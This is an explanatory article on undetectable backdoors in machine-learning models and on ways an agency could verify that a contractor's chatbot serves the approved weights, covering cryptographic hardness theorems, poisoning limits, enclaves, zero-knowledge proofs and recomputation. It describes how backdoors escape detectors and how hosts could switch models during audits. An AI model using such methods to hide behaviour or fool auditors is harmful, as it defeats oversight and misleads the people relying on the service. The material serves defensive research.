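A test's advantage is its detection rate minus its false alarm rate, so blind guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. Two sources of models are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. Both terms are defined relative to a size n, such as the length of a secret key in bits. As n grows, an efficient test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and a negligible advantage shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. Trying every possible key would tell the sources apart, but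 it isn't efficient because each extra bit doubles the number of keys.

Such a guarantee doesn't establish how large n must be to hide a backdoor in a particular network. It also depends on the unproven assumption that some mathematical problem is hard, though this is often an assumption that modern encryption also depends on.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to backdoors. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. It then sells applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as different last digits in the loan amount.

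A backdoor is undetectable, relative to a given training procedure, if the altered model is computationally indistinguishable from one trained honestly with that procedure. It is *black-box* undetectable if this holds for a verifier that has access only to the model's outputs, and *white-box* undetectable if it holds even for a verifier that can also read every weight.

Their first theorem applies to models from any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under this assumption, an adversary can plant a backdoor that is undetectable with black-box access and that outsiders can't learn to use, even after seeing examples of its use. A verifier that reads the weights might still notice the tampering.

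The white-box theorems cover far fewer models. The main one concerns random Fourier features, a method that produces networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never adjusts. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids, are hard to solve. A similar result covers another type of network with one hidden layer. In both cases, the dishonest trainer can run the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A proof that training ran as specified is therefore not enough unless it also covers the source of randomness.

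### A typical model or a particular file

A white-box theorem establishes that a verifier can't tell a backdoored model from a freshly trained clean one, but the backdoored model can still differ from any particular clean model. Suppose the agency writes down 100 coin tosses, and an intruder replaces the list with 100 tosses of his own. The new list will pass any test of randomness, but it will differ from a copy of the old one in about 50 places. Similarly, an agency that kept the hash of the approved weights can detect a backdoor that someone adds later, even a white-box undetectable one, without solving any lattice problem.

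Comparing the weights with the old baseline stops helping when the agency expects them to change. If the contractor proposes a retrained model as an update, every weight may differ even if the contractor is honest. The agency then has to judge whether the new model looks like the product of honest training, which is the question the theorems are about. For an agency with weight access, the white-box results therefore matter at approval and at each update, but not in between.

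With output-only access, even a full copy of the baseline may not help a verifier detect a change. In the first 2022 theorem, the verifier can query both the original and the altered model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it still can't find an input on which the two differ (one where D(x) is not zero), because finding one without the key would be as hard as forging a digital signature. Under the theorem, the agency could send the same questions to its own copy and to the contractor's service for years and still find no difference. Reading the altered weights wouldn't help it find a differing input either, although it might show that someone had tampered with them.

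The theorem also applies to near-tie tests such as B3IT, which rely on an edit slightly shifting the scores on unrelated prompts. It describes altered models whose outputs on those prompts don't shift at all, so these tests would miss them.

The guarantee doesn't cover the prepaid-card edit. It requires that ordinary traffic almost never activate the backdoor, but real claimants do activate this edit, so the agency could find it by sending enough of their questions to both models. The theorem is more relevant to an adversary who submits the triggering input himself, like the bank's loan applicants. If the agency used a model to screen applications, the adversary could be a fraudulent claimant who had bought the right wording.

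### What later work extends

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result using *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs of the same size and behaviour it came from. The paper proves that an adversary can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor after any training procedure, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their models. An agency that approves an ordinary open model has no reason to accept an obfuscated one. The version for language models also assumes a suitable way of hiding messages in normal-looking text, and the researchers describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

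In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) cover widely used image classifiers, including vision transformers. A pre-trained classifier is a single file, so there is no known distribution of clean models in which to hide a backdoored one. The researchers create one by adding random noise to the original weights. They then prove that no efficient test can tell their backdoored models from the noisy copies, assuming that it is hard to detect a faint pattern confined to a few variables in noisy data (the *sparse PCA* problem). If the original also separates its classes clearly enough, the noisy copies classify every image as the original does.

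The detector in this theorem doesn't have the original weights. A verifier that does have them would see immediately that they had changed, which is enough if the contract forbids any change. But subtracting the original weights would leave noise with or without a backdoor, so a verifier that tolerates small random changes might still be unable to tell whether there was one.

The experiments show another way a baseline helps. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, equivalent to guessing correctly 56% of the time. But the backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. If the noisy copies do classify every image as the original does, they keep its accuracy, and a verifier that had recorded that accuracy could often identify the backdoored models by testing them on enough images. The theorem describes networks as they become ever wider,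 so the experiments don't contradict it, but it offers the tested models little protection against this check.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that some backdoors escape even a verifier with unlimited computing power. Their networks can be deep but must meet three conditions:

- The first layer compresses the input using random weights that training never changes.
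- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

If the first layer reduces n inputs to m numbers, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is roughly √(m/n), and no test can distinguish them with a larger advantage. Compressing a million inputs to 100 numbers would give about 0.01, ignoring some slowly growing factors. Unlike the backdoor in the bank example, this one lets the key holder find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which could help disguise a suspicious input as a harmless one.

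A proof about an ideal procedure doesn't show how well real software hides a backdoor. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) programmed the main 2022 white-box construction, ran statistical tests on the weights and outputs, and detected no difference from clean models. However, most of the tests used an approximation to the distribution in the proof, and a finite set of tests can't rule out that a better test would find a difference.

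| Result | Models covered | Verifier's access | What it can't tell the altered model from | Evidence beyond the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first theorem | Any classifier | Output-only | The original model | None |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box theorems | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Weights | Freshly trained models | Statistical tests by Collins and colleagues on one kind |
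| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated neural networks | Weights | Honest obfuscated models | None |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Weights | Noisy copies of the original | Tests with three detectors |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet three conditions | Weights | Freshly trained models, up to a small error | A small demonstration on images |

### Do the theorems reach deployed language models?

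The black-box theorem is the easiest to apply to a hosted chatbot. A host that returns only text can run any program, so the agency can't rule out a password-like backdoor by asking questions. None of the white-box theorems in the table covers a language model trained in the usual way and released without obfuscation.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. They are right if they mean that no detector works against every possible backdoor, but this doesn't imply that backdoors in practice will escape detection. WeightWatch flagged nearly all the triggered conversations in most of the language models it was tested on, though those backdoors had not been proven undetectable.

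*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a theorem in the verifier's favour. It applies to an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which tell the model when to misbehave. To install the backdoor, the attacker has to get the model to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn the same rule by running the same training, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

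Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each one to print a fixed phrase whenever a list of 16 numbers satisfied a secret rule. The defender had the same number of labelled lists and tried to learn the rule, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on one position in the list | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
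| Depends on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the harder rule, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly. They had memorised many of the examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

This is of limited help to the agency, because the defender needs examples of the trigger and the agency doesn't know that payment cards are involved. However, Kaneko found that an existing search tool could get usable examples from the altered model itself when the trigger combined up to eight phrases. With ten phrases, most attempts failed.

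More importantly, the contractor can write to the weights directly, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Kaneko notes that other researchers have built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They claim that nobody can find an input that activates the hidden behaviour, even by studying the weights. Even if they are right, a hash comparison would still show that the weights have changed.

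### Removing a change without finding it

The agency can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Replacing the deployed file with the approved one undoes every change to the weights since approval, including any that no test could have found. The agency could require this every week, but it would still need to know that the contractor was running the restored file.

Training the suspect model a little further is a less reliable remedy. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an adversary can prepare any neural network so that standard further training does not change it. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some setups, but not consistently.

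*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) offers methods that don't require a clean copy. It compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs without your having to see them. The methods build on an older technique for getting correct answers from a faulty program.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round to 0 after 999,999, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of inputs. To find 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 600,000, and asks for 37 + 600,000 and 45 − 600,000. The program returns 600,037 and 400,045, and the user has it add these to get 82. The user never asks for 37 + 45 directly, so an error on that sum does no harm. Each attempt involves three calculations and has about a 39% chance of including an error (1 − 0.85³). If the attempts are independent, the majority answer from 101 of them is wrong at most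 about 1% of the time.

The same idea works for a model whose correct outputs follow a straight line. Suppose the correct weekly benefit is $200 minus half the claimant's income, but someone has altered the model to return $0 for an income of $100. The verifier can ask about incomes of $40 and $70 instead. The model returns $180 and $165, and extending the line to $100 gives the correct $150. The full method repeats this with random inputs and takes the median, so a few bad answers don't change the result.

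The process amplifies small errors. If the model had returned $181 and $164, the estimate would have been $147, so two errors of $1 would have become an error of $3. In the basic method, this amplification is roughly proportional to the number of input variables.

The methods of Goldwasser and colleagues use only the model's outputs and don't assume that its supplier was honest. They require the model to be accurate on average, which the verifier can check with a modest number of labelled examples. They also assume that the inputs follow a suitable distribution and that the correct answers have a simple mathematical form, which is a linear or polynomial function for some methods and a yes-or-no rule, such as a shallow decision tree, for another. In general, the verifier has to take these assumptions about the inputs and correct answers on trust.

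A benefits chatbot doesn't meet the last condition, because there is no known formula for working out the right advice about payment cards from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. The 2024 paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real models.

### When the baseline already has the backdoor

If the approved model already contained a backdoor, ΔW is zero and the hash matches. Reinstalling the baseline would restore the backdoor. The 2024 methods don't use a baseline, so they could still remove it, but only for the simple kinds of task they cover.

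For other models, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the trainer prove that it followed an agreed procedure. The agency would also have to supply the random numbers, or several organisations could generate them together, in which case only one would need to be honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach also assumes that the agency can specify the training procedure, which is unrealistic if it hired the trainer for its expertise.

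The agency can avoid part of the problem by fine-tuning a public model on its own machines. The publisher of a general-purpose model probably doesn't know that a benefits office will use it, so the publisher is unlikely to have planted advice about a particular prepaid card. It could still have planted a backdoor that a secret key activates in any service built on the model.

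## How can the verifier know that the model it tested is the one users get?

Restoring the approved file removes every later edit to the weights, but only from the copy that the contractor restores. The contractor could show the agency that copy and serve claimants from another, or send the agency's questions to the approved model and everyone else's to an altered one. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, mention a version of this deception called fairwashing, in which a provider gives auditors an unbiased model and users a biased one.

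A more sensitive test doesn't help against this audit-time switching. If the approved baseline always answers the verifier, then for every possible test

Pr(alarm | users get an altered model) = Pr(alarm | users get the baseline) = α

where α is the false alarm rate. The test never reaches the altered model, so it can't do better than chance. In the same way, a perfect comparison of one weight file reveals nothing about a second file on the same server.

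Testing through ordinary claimants' accounts makes switching harder, because the host has to guess who is asking. To rule out switching, the verifier needs evidence about the answers users received, and the host has to commit to that evidence before it learns which answers the verifier will check.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an *enclave*, a sealed-off environment with encrypted memory that the machine's operator can't read or change. The chip also holds a secret key that nobody can extract, and it uses this key to sign a record of the software it started. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to connect a model's test results to its later answers. In the agency's case, their protocol would work like this:

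1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement containing a hash of the image and the new key.
2. The contractor checks the statement and sends the model in encrypted form, which only this enclave can read. The enclave computes the model's hash.
3. The agency sends its test program and questions in the same way. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement in a public log, giving the score and the hashes of the model, program and questions.
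4. To serve claimants, a fresh enclave loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the one in the log. It returns each answer with a signed statement covering the model's hash, the question, the answer and the test score.

To check an answer, a user verifies the signature with the hardware maker's public key. They compare the image's hash with that of the published image, which anyone can rebuild, and the model's hash with the one in the log. They also check that the signed question and answer match what they sent and received.

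The contractor could still run a second, altered model outside the enclave, but it couldn't get signatures for that model's answers. The signatures only help if someone checks them, and a claimant asking about housing support won't. The agency could check them by having claimants use its own website, which would discard any answer without a valid signature.

The protocol would also let the agency reuse its secret queries, because the contractor never sees them. The queries stay encrypted until they are inside the enclave, and only the overall score comes out.

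The prototype was slow because it ran on Amazon's enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version on a GPU. A 400-token answer would take over three and a half minutes instead of two seconds. The price was $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. If the benefits chatbot wrote 2 million answers of 400 tokens a year, the bill would rise from $960 to $46,400. The researchers expect that GPUs with their own secure mode could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they haven't built that version.

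Limited memory forced them to use a 4-bit model, so they had an enclave quantize the original model and sign the hashes of both versions. The agency would then not have to reproduce the contractor's conversion bit for bit. The agency should still test the 4-bit version, since claimants would use that one.

The verifier has to trust the hardware maker, which in the prototype is also the cloud company. Researchers have found attacks on several kinds of enclave, and a broken enclave could sign false statements. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running every step on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which signatures to rely on. This makes the evidence harder to forge, but a flaw in any one enclave could then expose the model and the secret questions.

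### Proving that the committed weights gave the answer

Zero-knowledge proofs let the verifier check which weights produced an answer without relying on a trusted chip. The host publishes a commitment to the approved weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that running those weights on the user's question gives that answer. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer, and learns nothing else about the weights.

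Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the host has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof for an answer that the committed weights wouldn't give. This holds for any edit that changes the answer, however small or well disguised.

The drawback is the extra computation, because the host has to do cryptographic work for every elementary step. Anchuri and colleagues put the usual overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more. When they ran zkLLM, a proof system designed for language models, on Llama-2-7B, a proof took 388 seconds. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. If every token needs its own proof, a 2,000-token answer from that model would take over 18 days to prove.

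The agency could instead ask for proofs of a few answers after claimants have received them. At 388 seconds per token, proving a 400-token answer would take about 43 hours, so one GPU could prove about 17 answers a month, or 200 a year. But if the prepaid-card edit affects one answer in 10,000, a random sample of 200 would have only a 2% chance of including an altered answer.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a much faster protocol that checks a random part of the computation:

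1. Someone the verifier trusts publishes a commitment to the approved weights.
2. The host answers the question and records every activation along the way. It sends the answer with a commitment to this record.
3. The verifier picks a random path back through the network. It starts from one of the output numbers, moves to one of the numbers in the previous layer that feed into it, and continues to the input.
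4. The host reveals the weights and activations needed to check the path, and the verifier recomputes each number on it.

Suppose a number on the path depends on activations of 2 and 3, with committed weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Their weighted sum should be 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the host used an altered weight of −0.1, it would have recorded 0.7, and the check would fail.

The host commits to its record using a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes them again until only one value is left. It can then prove that an entry was in a list of a million by supplying about 20 hashes, so it can commit to the whole record but reveal only a little of it.

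| On Llama-2-7B | zkLLM | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Host's extra work | 388 seconds | About 6 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 183 kilobytes | About 3.4 megabytes |
| Verifier's work | 2.36 seconds | About 12 milliseconds |
| Guarantee | Exact, under cryptographic assumptions | Statistical, and partly based on experiments |

A host could easily afford 6 milliseconds on every answer, so it would have to commit before knowing which answers the agency would check.

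The guarantee is weaker, however. Anchuri and colleagues prove a theorem about a host that runs a substitute model and honestly records its activations. The theorem requires *trace separation*, meaning that models with very different outputs also have very different activations, and it requires that a random path reveal such differences. If these conditions fail with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂, a substitute whose answer is far from the correct one passes with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂.

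Only experiments show whether real models meet these conditions. The main test on a language model compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the version before chat training, using 25 texts. The mismatches averaged about 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last, and all were above 0.01. Anchuri and colleagues also tried several ways of forging a record, and none passed. They stress that these results don't cover every possible adversary.

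They leave the security of language models as an open problem when the host may return any answer with any record. They also show that one path can't guarantee a detection probability above 1/N, where N is the number of activations in the widest layer, or about 0.02% for a layer of 4,096. Guaranteeing a 95% chance of detection would take at least 12,000 paths. If the proofs shared no data, they would total about 42 gigabytes, three times the size of the model.

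The prepaid-card edit would be a hard case. Chat training changed Llama's matrices by about 5% on average in relative norm, and a narrow edit could change them far less. The theorem also covers only questions on which the two models' answers differ substantially, so it guarantees nothing for most of the chatbot's traffic.

### Recomputing the answers

If the verifier has its own copy of the approved model, it doesn't need a proof because it can run the model itself and compare outputs. This works best if both sides use exactly the same set-up, so that honest runs match bit for bit. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for verifiable AI services that settles disputes this way, by checking whether two outputs are equal.

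Exact repetition would also let the agency compare two contractors. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol for two servers, at least one of which is honest. If the servers' answers differ, the verifier searches for the step where their computations diverged, halving the range of possible steps each round. With a million steps, the search would take about 20 rounds, and the verifier would then have to recompute only one step.

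When the hardware varies, the verifier has to allow for rounding differences. Karvonen and colleagues' method measures how far each returned token is from the one the verifier would have chosen. Many systems add random noise to each candidate token's score and choose the token with the highest total. If the host shares its random seed, the verifier can reproduce the noise. Suppose "transfer" scores 2.0 with noise of 0.3, and "card" scores 1.5 with noise of 0.6. The totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so the verifier expects "transfer". If the host returned "card", the margin is 0.2, and the host can attribute the difference to rounding only if rounding errors could plausibly be that large.

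Averaged over 300 tokens, these margins separated 4-bit models from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999. Reported tests of the method cover quantization, sampling errors and simulated bugs, but not selective edits. Averaging would hide an edit that affects one answer in 10,000, so the agency should look at the largest margins in each answer. Karvonen and colleagues mention variants of the score that give more weight to rare, large deviations.

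Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it. A model writes one token at a time, but the verifier can feed the finished text through its own copy all at once, which is often three to five times as fast. At the GPU price above, checking all 2 million answers would cost roughly $190 to $320 a year, plus a little for processing the questions. The agency could afford to check every answer, so it wouldn't need to know the trigger or be lucky with its sample. Even a false alarm rate of 0.01% per answer would wrongly flag 200 answers a year, about as many as the edit affects. A person could read all the flagged answers in a few days and would probably notice how many were about payment without a bank account.

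For this to work, the agency needs the seed and settings for each request and the text the claimant received. The agency should record that text on its own website, because a dishonest contractor could log the approved model's answers instead of the ones it sent.

Some methods compare activations instead of tokens and need even less text. One by Karvonen and colleagues recognised 4-bit quantization from two output tokens. But they point out that matching activations show only that the model could have processed the text, because the host could have got the text elsewhere and run it through the approved model afterwards.

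Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose running the recomputation on a separate, isolated server, so that the machines serving users can be built for speed and only the isolated server has to be highly secure. Their aim is to stop an intruder from smuggling a model's weights out in its answers. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, recomputation cut the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5%. By their estimate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. (The paper gives the false alarm rate as 1% in its abstract but 0.01% later on.) This limit protects a huge file much better than it protects one answer, because choosing between a card and a bank transfer may take only one bit.

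### Spot-checks when the weights are secret

A client that can't have a copy of the host's weights can't recompute anything on its own machine. AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, moves the recomputation into an enclave on the host's side, for both fine-tuning and inference.

The host runs the model on its normal hardware and divides the layers into blocks. It stores the activations at the boundaries between blocks and sends the client their hashes. Later, the client picks some blocks at random. The enclave loads only those blocks and checks the stored activations against the hashes. It then recomputes each block and compares the result with the stored output. Each block's output is the next block's input, so the enclave can check blocks separately and never has to hold the whole model.

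If the host altered 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checks 10 at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (900/1,000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 65%.

The chance of detection falls quickly with fewer altered blocks. With 10 altered blocks it is just under 10%, and with one it is 1%. The study reports similar results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When someone altered 20% of the parameters at a single training step, checking 30% of the blocks detected the change 51% of the time with four layers per block and 76% of the time with two.

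The study recommends that the client start checking only after the host has submitted all its commitments, because earlier checks can reveal which blocks the client prefers to check.

For inference on the Llama model, with four layers per block, AFTUNE added 4% to the response time and stored 0.84 megabytes per request. A check took about 12.5 seconds. The benefits chatbot would generate about 1.7 terabytes of records a year.

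Rounding is a more serious problem. The study found that in the 16-bit bfloat16 format, rounding errors from honest computation can be large enough to hide a harmful change to the activations. It recommends at least 32-bit precision for checking inference, which would double the agency's file from 16 to 32 gigabytes. Changes made to the weights during training were much easier to distinguish from rounding errors. Two published methods of planting backdoors, applied to four layers, both caused large deviations in the altered blocks. The client would still have to pick one of those blocks to detect the deviations.

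### Proving that an update stays within limits

If the contractor may fine-tune the approved model, the agency may want to limit how much the weights can change, but the contractor may not want to reveal the new ones. In the scheme by Shang and colleagues, the contractor commits to the new weights and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the weight difference ΔW stays within an agreed limit on norm, rank or sparsity, without revealing ΔW.

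The rank proof turns a matrix into a polynomial, using its entries as coefficients. Take a ΔW with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), which has rank 1. The polynomial is

1 + 2y + 3x + 6xy = (1 + 3x)(1 + 2y).

A polynomial splits into one factor in x and one in y only if its matrix has rank 1. The contractor commits to the factors before the verifier picks a random point. At x = 2 and y = 5, both sides equal 77. If the last entry were 7 instead of 6, the matrix would have rank 2 and the left side would be 87.

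A rank-8 update is a sum of eight products, each of a column vector and a row vector. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a contractor whose update has a higher rank would pass the check at a random point with probability below 2⁻²⁴³. The sparsity proof also relies on random checks. In 500 trials of each proof, both rejected every update that broke the rule.

The reported results for the norm proof don't match the paper's settings. The proof adds the entries of ΔW together with random plus and minus signs, 40 times over, and accepts if every total is below a threshold. With those settings, the threshold formula gives about 4.4 times the permitted norm. If an update's norm is 1.5 times the permitted norm, so is the standard deviation of each total, and each total has only about a 0.3% chance of exceeding the threshold. The proof should therefore reject such an update about 13% of the time, but Shang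 and colleagues report 498 rejections in 500 trials. The agency shouldn't rely on the norm proof until someone explains the discrepancy.

Producing the proofs for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, took 6.2 minutes. The proofs totaled 1.7 megabytes and took about a hundredth of a second to check. Rank proofs for an 8-billion-parameter model would take just under four hours on one processor core, at 28.6 seconds for each 4,096-by-4,096 block. But the prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so a real system could take longer.

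An update that stays within the limits can still be harmful, because the limits restrict how the weights change, not what the model recommends. The AuditBench models learned their hidden behaviours through adapters, so a policy that allowed adapters of that rank would have allowed all 56 of them. A norm limit restricts how far the model's scores can move, but when two answers are nearly tied, a tiny movement can change which one the model gives. A rank or sparsity proof can stop a contractor from passing off a wholesale replacement as a small update, but the agency still has to test the updated model before approving it as the new baseline.

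### What the proofs assume

All these schemes need a trustworthy starting point. Anchuri and colleagues assume that someone committed to the correct weights at the end of training. AFTUNE assumes that the provider published the base model's hash before it had a contract with the client, when it had no reason to tamper with the model for that particular client. None of the schemes would reveal an edit already in the starting file. With an open model, the agency can at least compute the commitment itself from the publisher's copy.

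The proof may also use different numbers from the deployed file. Shang and colleagues' rank proof converts the weights to a fixed-point format and requires the rank to be exact. Rounding usually pushes the rank of a merged rank-8 adapter far above 8, so an honest contractor could not prove that the file it serves has a rank-8 update. It could prove this for the unrounded weights, but someone would still have to show that the rounded file came from those weights. An enclave could do the rounding and sign the hashes of both versions, as Schnabl and colleagues' enclave does for quantization, but the agency would then also have to trust the hardware maker.

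A proof about an update doesn't show that the updated model is the one answering claimants. The agency would need to combine the proof with attestation, recomputation or a proof of inference that uses the same commitment.

### What lies outside the weights

Even if the verifier knows which weights produced an answer, the contractor can still change what claimants read. The AFTUNE paper mentions providers that return stored answers without running the model, or alter the model's answers to influence the client's decisions. The table shows how the agency could cover the parts of the service that a commitment to the weights leaves out.

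| Part of the service | What the contractor could do | How the agency could check it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Add an instruction to recommend the card | Include the approved prompt in the attested software, or use it when recomputing |
| Filters | Block answers that mention free alternatives | Approve the filters along with the model, and recompute what they should have let through |
| Adapters loaded at run time | Leave the base file alone and add the change separately | Commit to every permitted adapter, and have the enclave refuse any others |
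| Routing | Send questions about payment to another model | Require evidence for every answer, not just for a sample server |
| Editing after generation | Replace a sentence before the claimant sees it | Compare the text on the claimant's screen with the signed or recomputed text |

Recomputation covers all five with a single comparison, as long as the agency starts from the claimant's original question, uses the approved set-up and compares the result with the text the claimant saw. Any unapproved step that changes the answer then causes a mismatch, but the agency still has to find out which step it was. Attestation covers only what runs inside the enclave, so if the contractor puts a filter or router outside it, the agency has to check that the signed text matches the text the claimant saw.

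### If the host refuses to cooperate

Nearly all these methods need the host to do something extra, so they are no use to a customer who can't insist on it.

| Method | What the host must provide | What the verifier trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Secure hardware, and a signed statement with each answer | The hardware maker and the published software |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | A great deal of computing for each proof | Cryptographic assumptions and the original commitment |
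| Random path | A commitment with each answer, and parts of the record on request | The original commitment, and experiments on a few models |
| Recomputation | The seed and settings for each answer | Its own computer and copy of the model |
| AFTUNE | Stored activations, their hashes, and an enclave for checking | The hardware maker and the base model's hash |
| Proof about an update | A commitment and a proof for each new version | Cryptographic assumptions and the base model's publisher |

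Recomputation is the only method that still partly works without the host's help. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so the host has no seed to share. Karvonen and colleagues used this approach to check outside providers of Llama 3.1 8B. It requires an open model and a service that lets the verifier set the temperature, and the host may recognise the verifier's questions. If the agency's contract set the temperature to zero for everyone, the agency could instead recompute claimants' real conversations from the text alone, so there would be no test questions to recognise. However, the chatbot's answers would become more repetitive.

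A host that refuses to provide evidence hasn't necessarily altered the model. It may have no secure hardware, or its weights may be a trade secret. The agency should therefore require the evidence in the contract before it hires anyone, and treat missing evidence as a failed check.

The agency also can't excuse occasional gaps in the evidence. The prepaid-card edit affects only one answer in 10,000, so a contractor could provide evidence for 99.99% of its answers and omit it only for the ones it altered. The agency's website could prevent this by withholding any answer that arrives without the required evidence and asking the claimant to try again.
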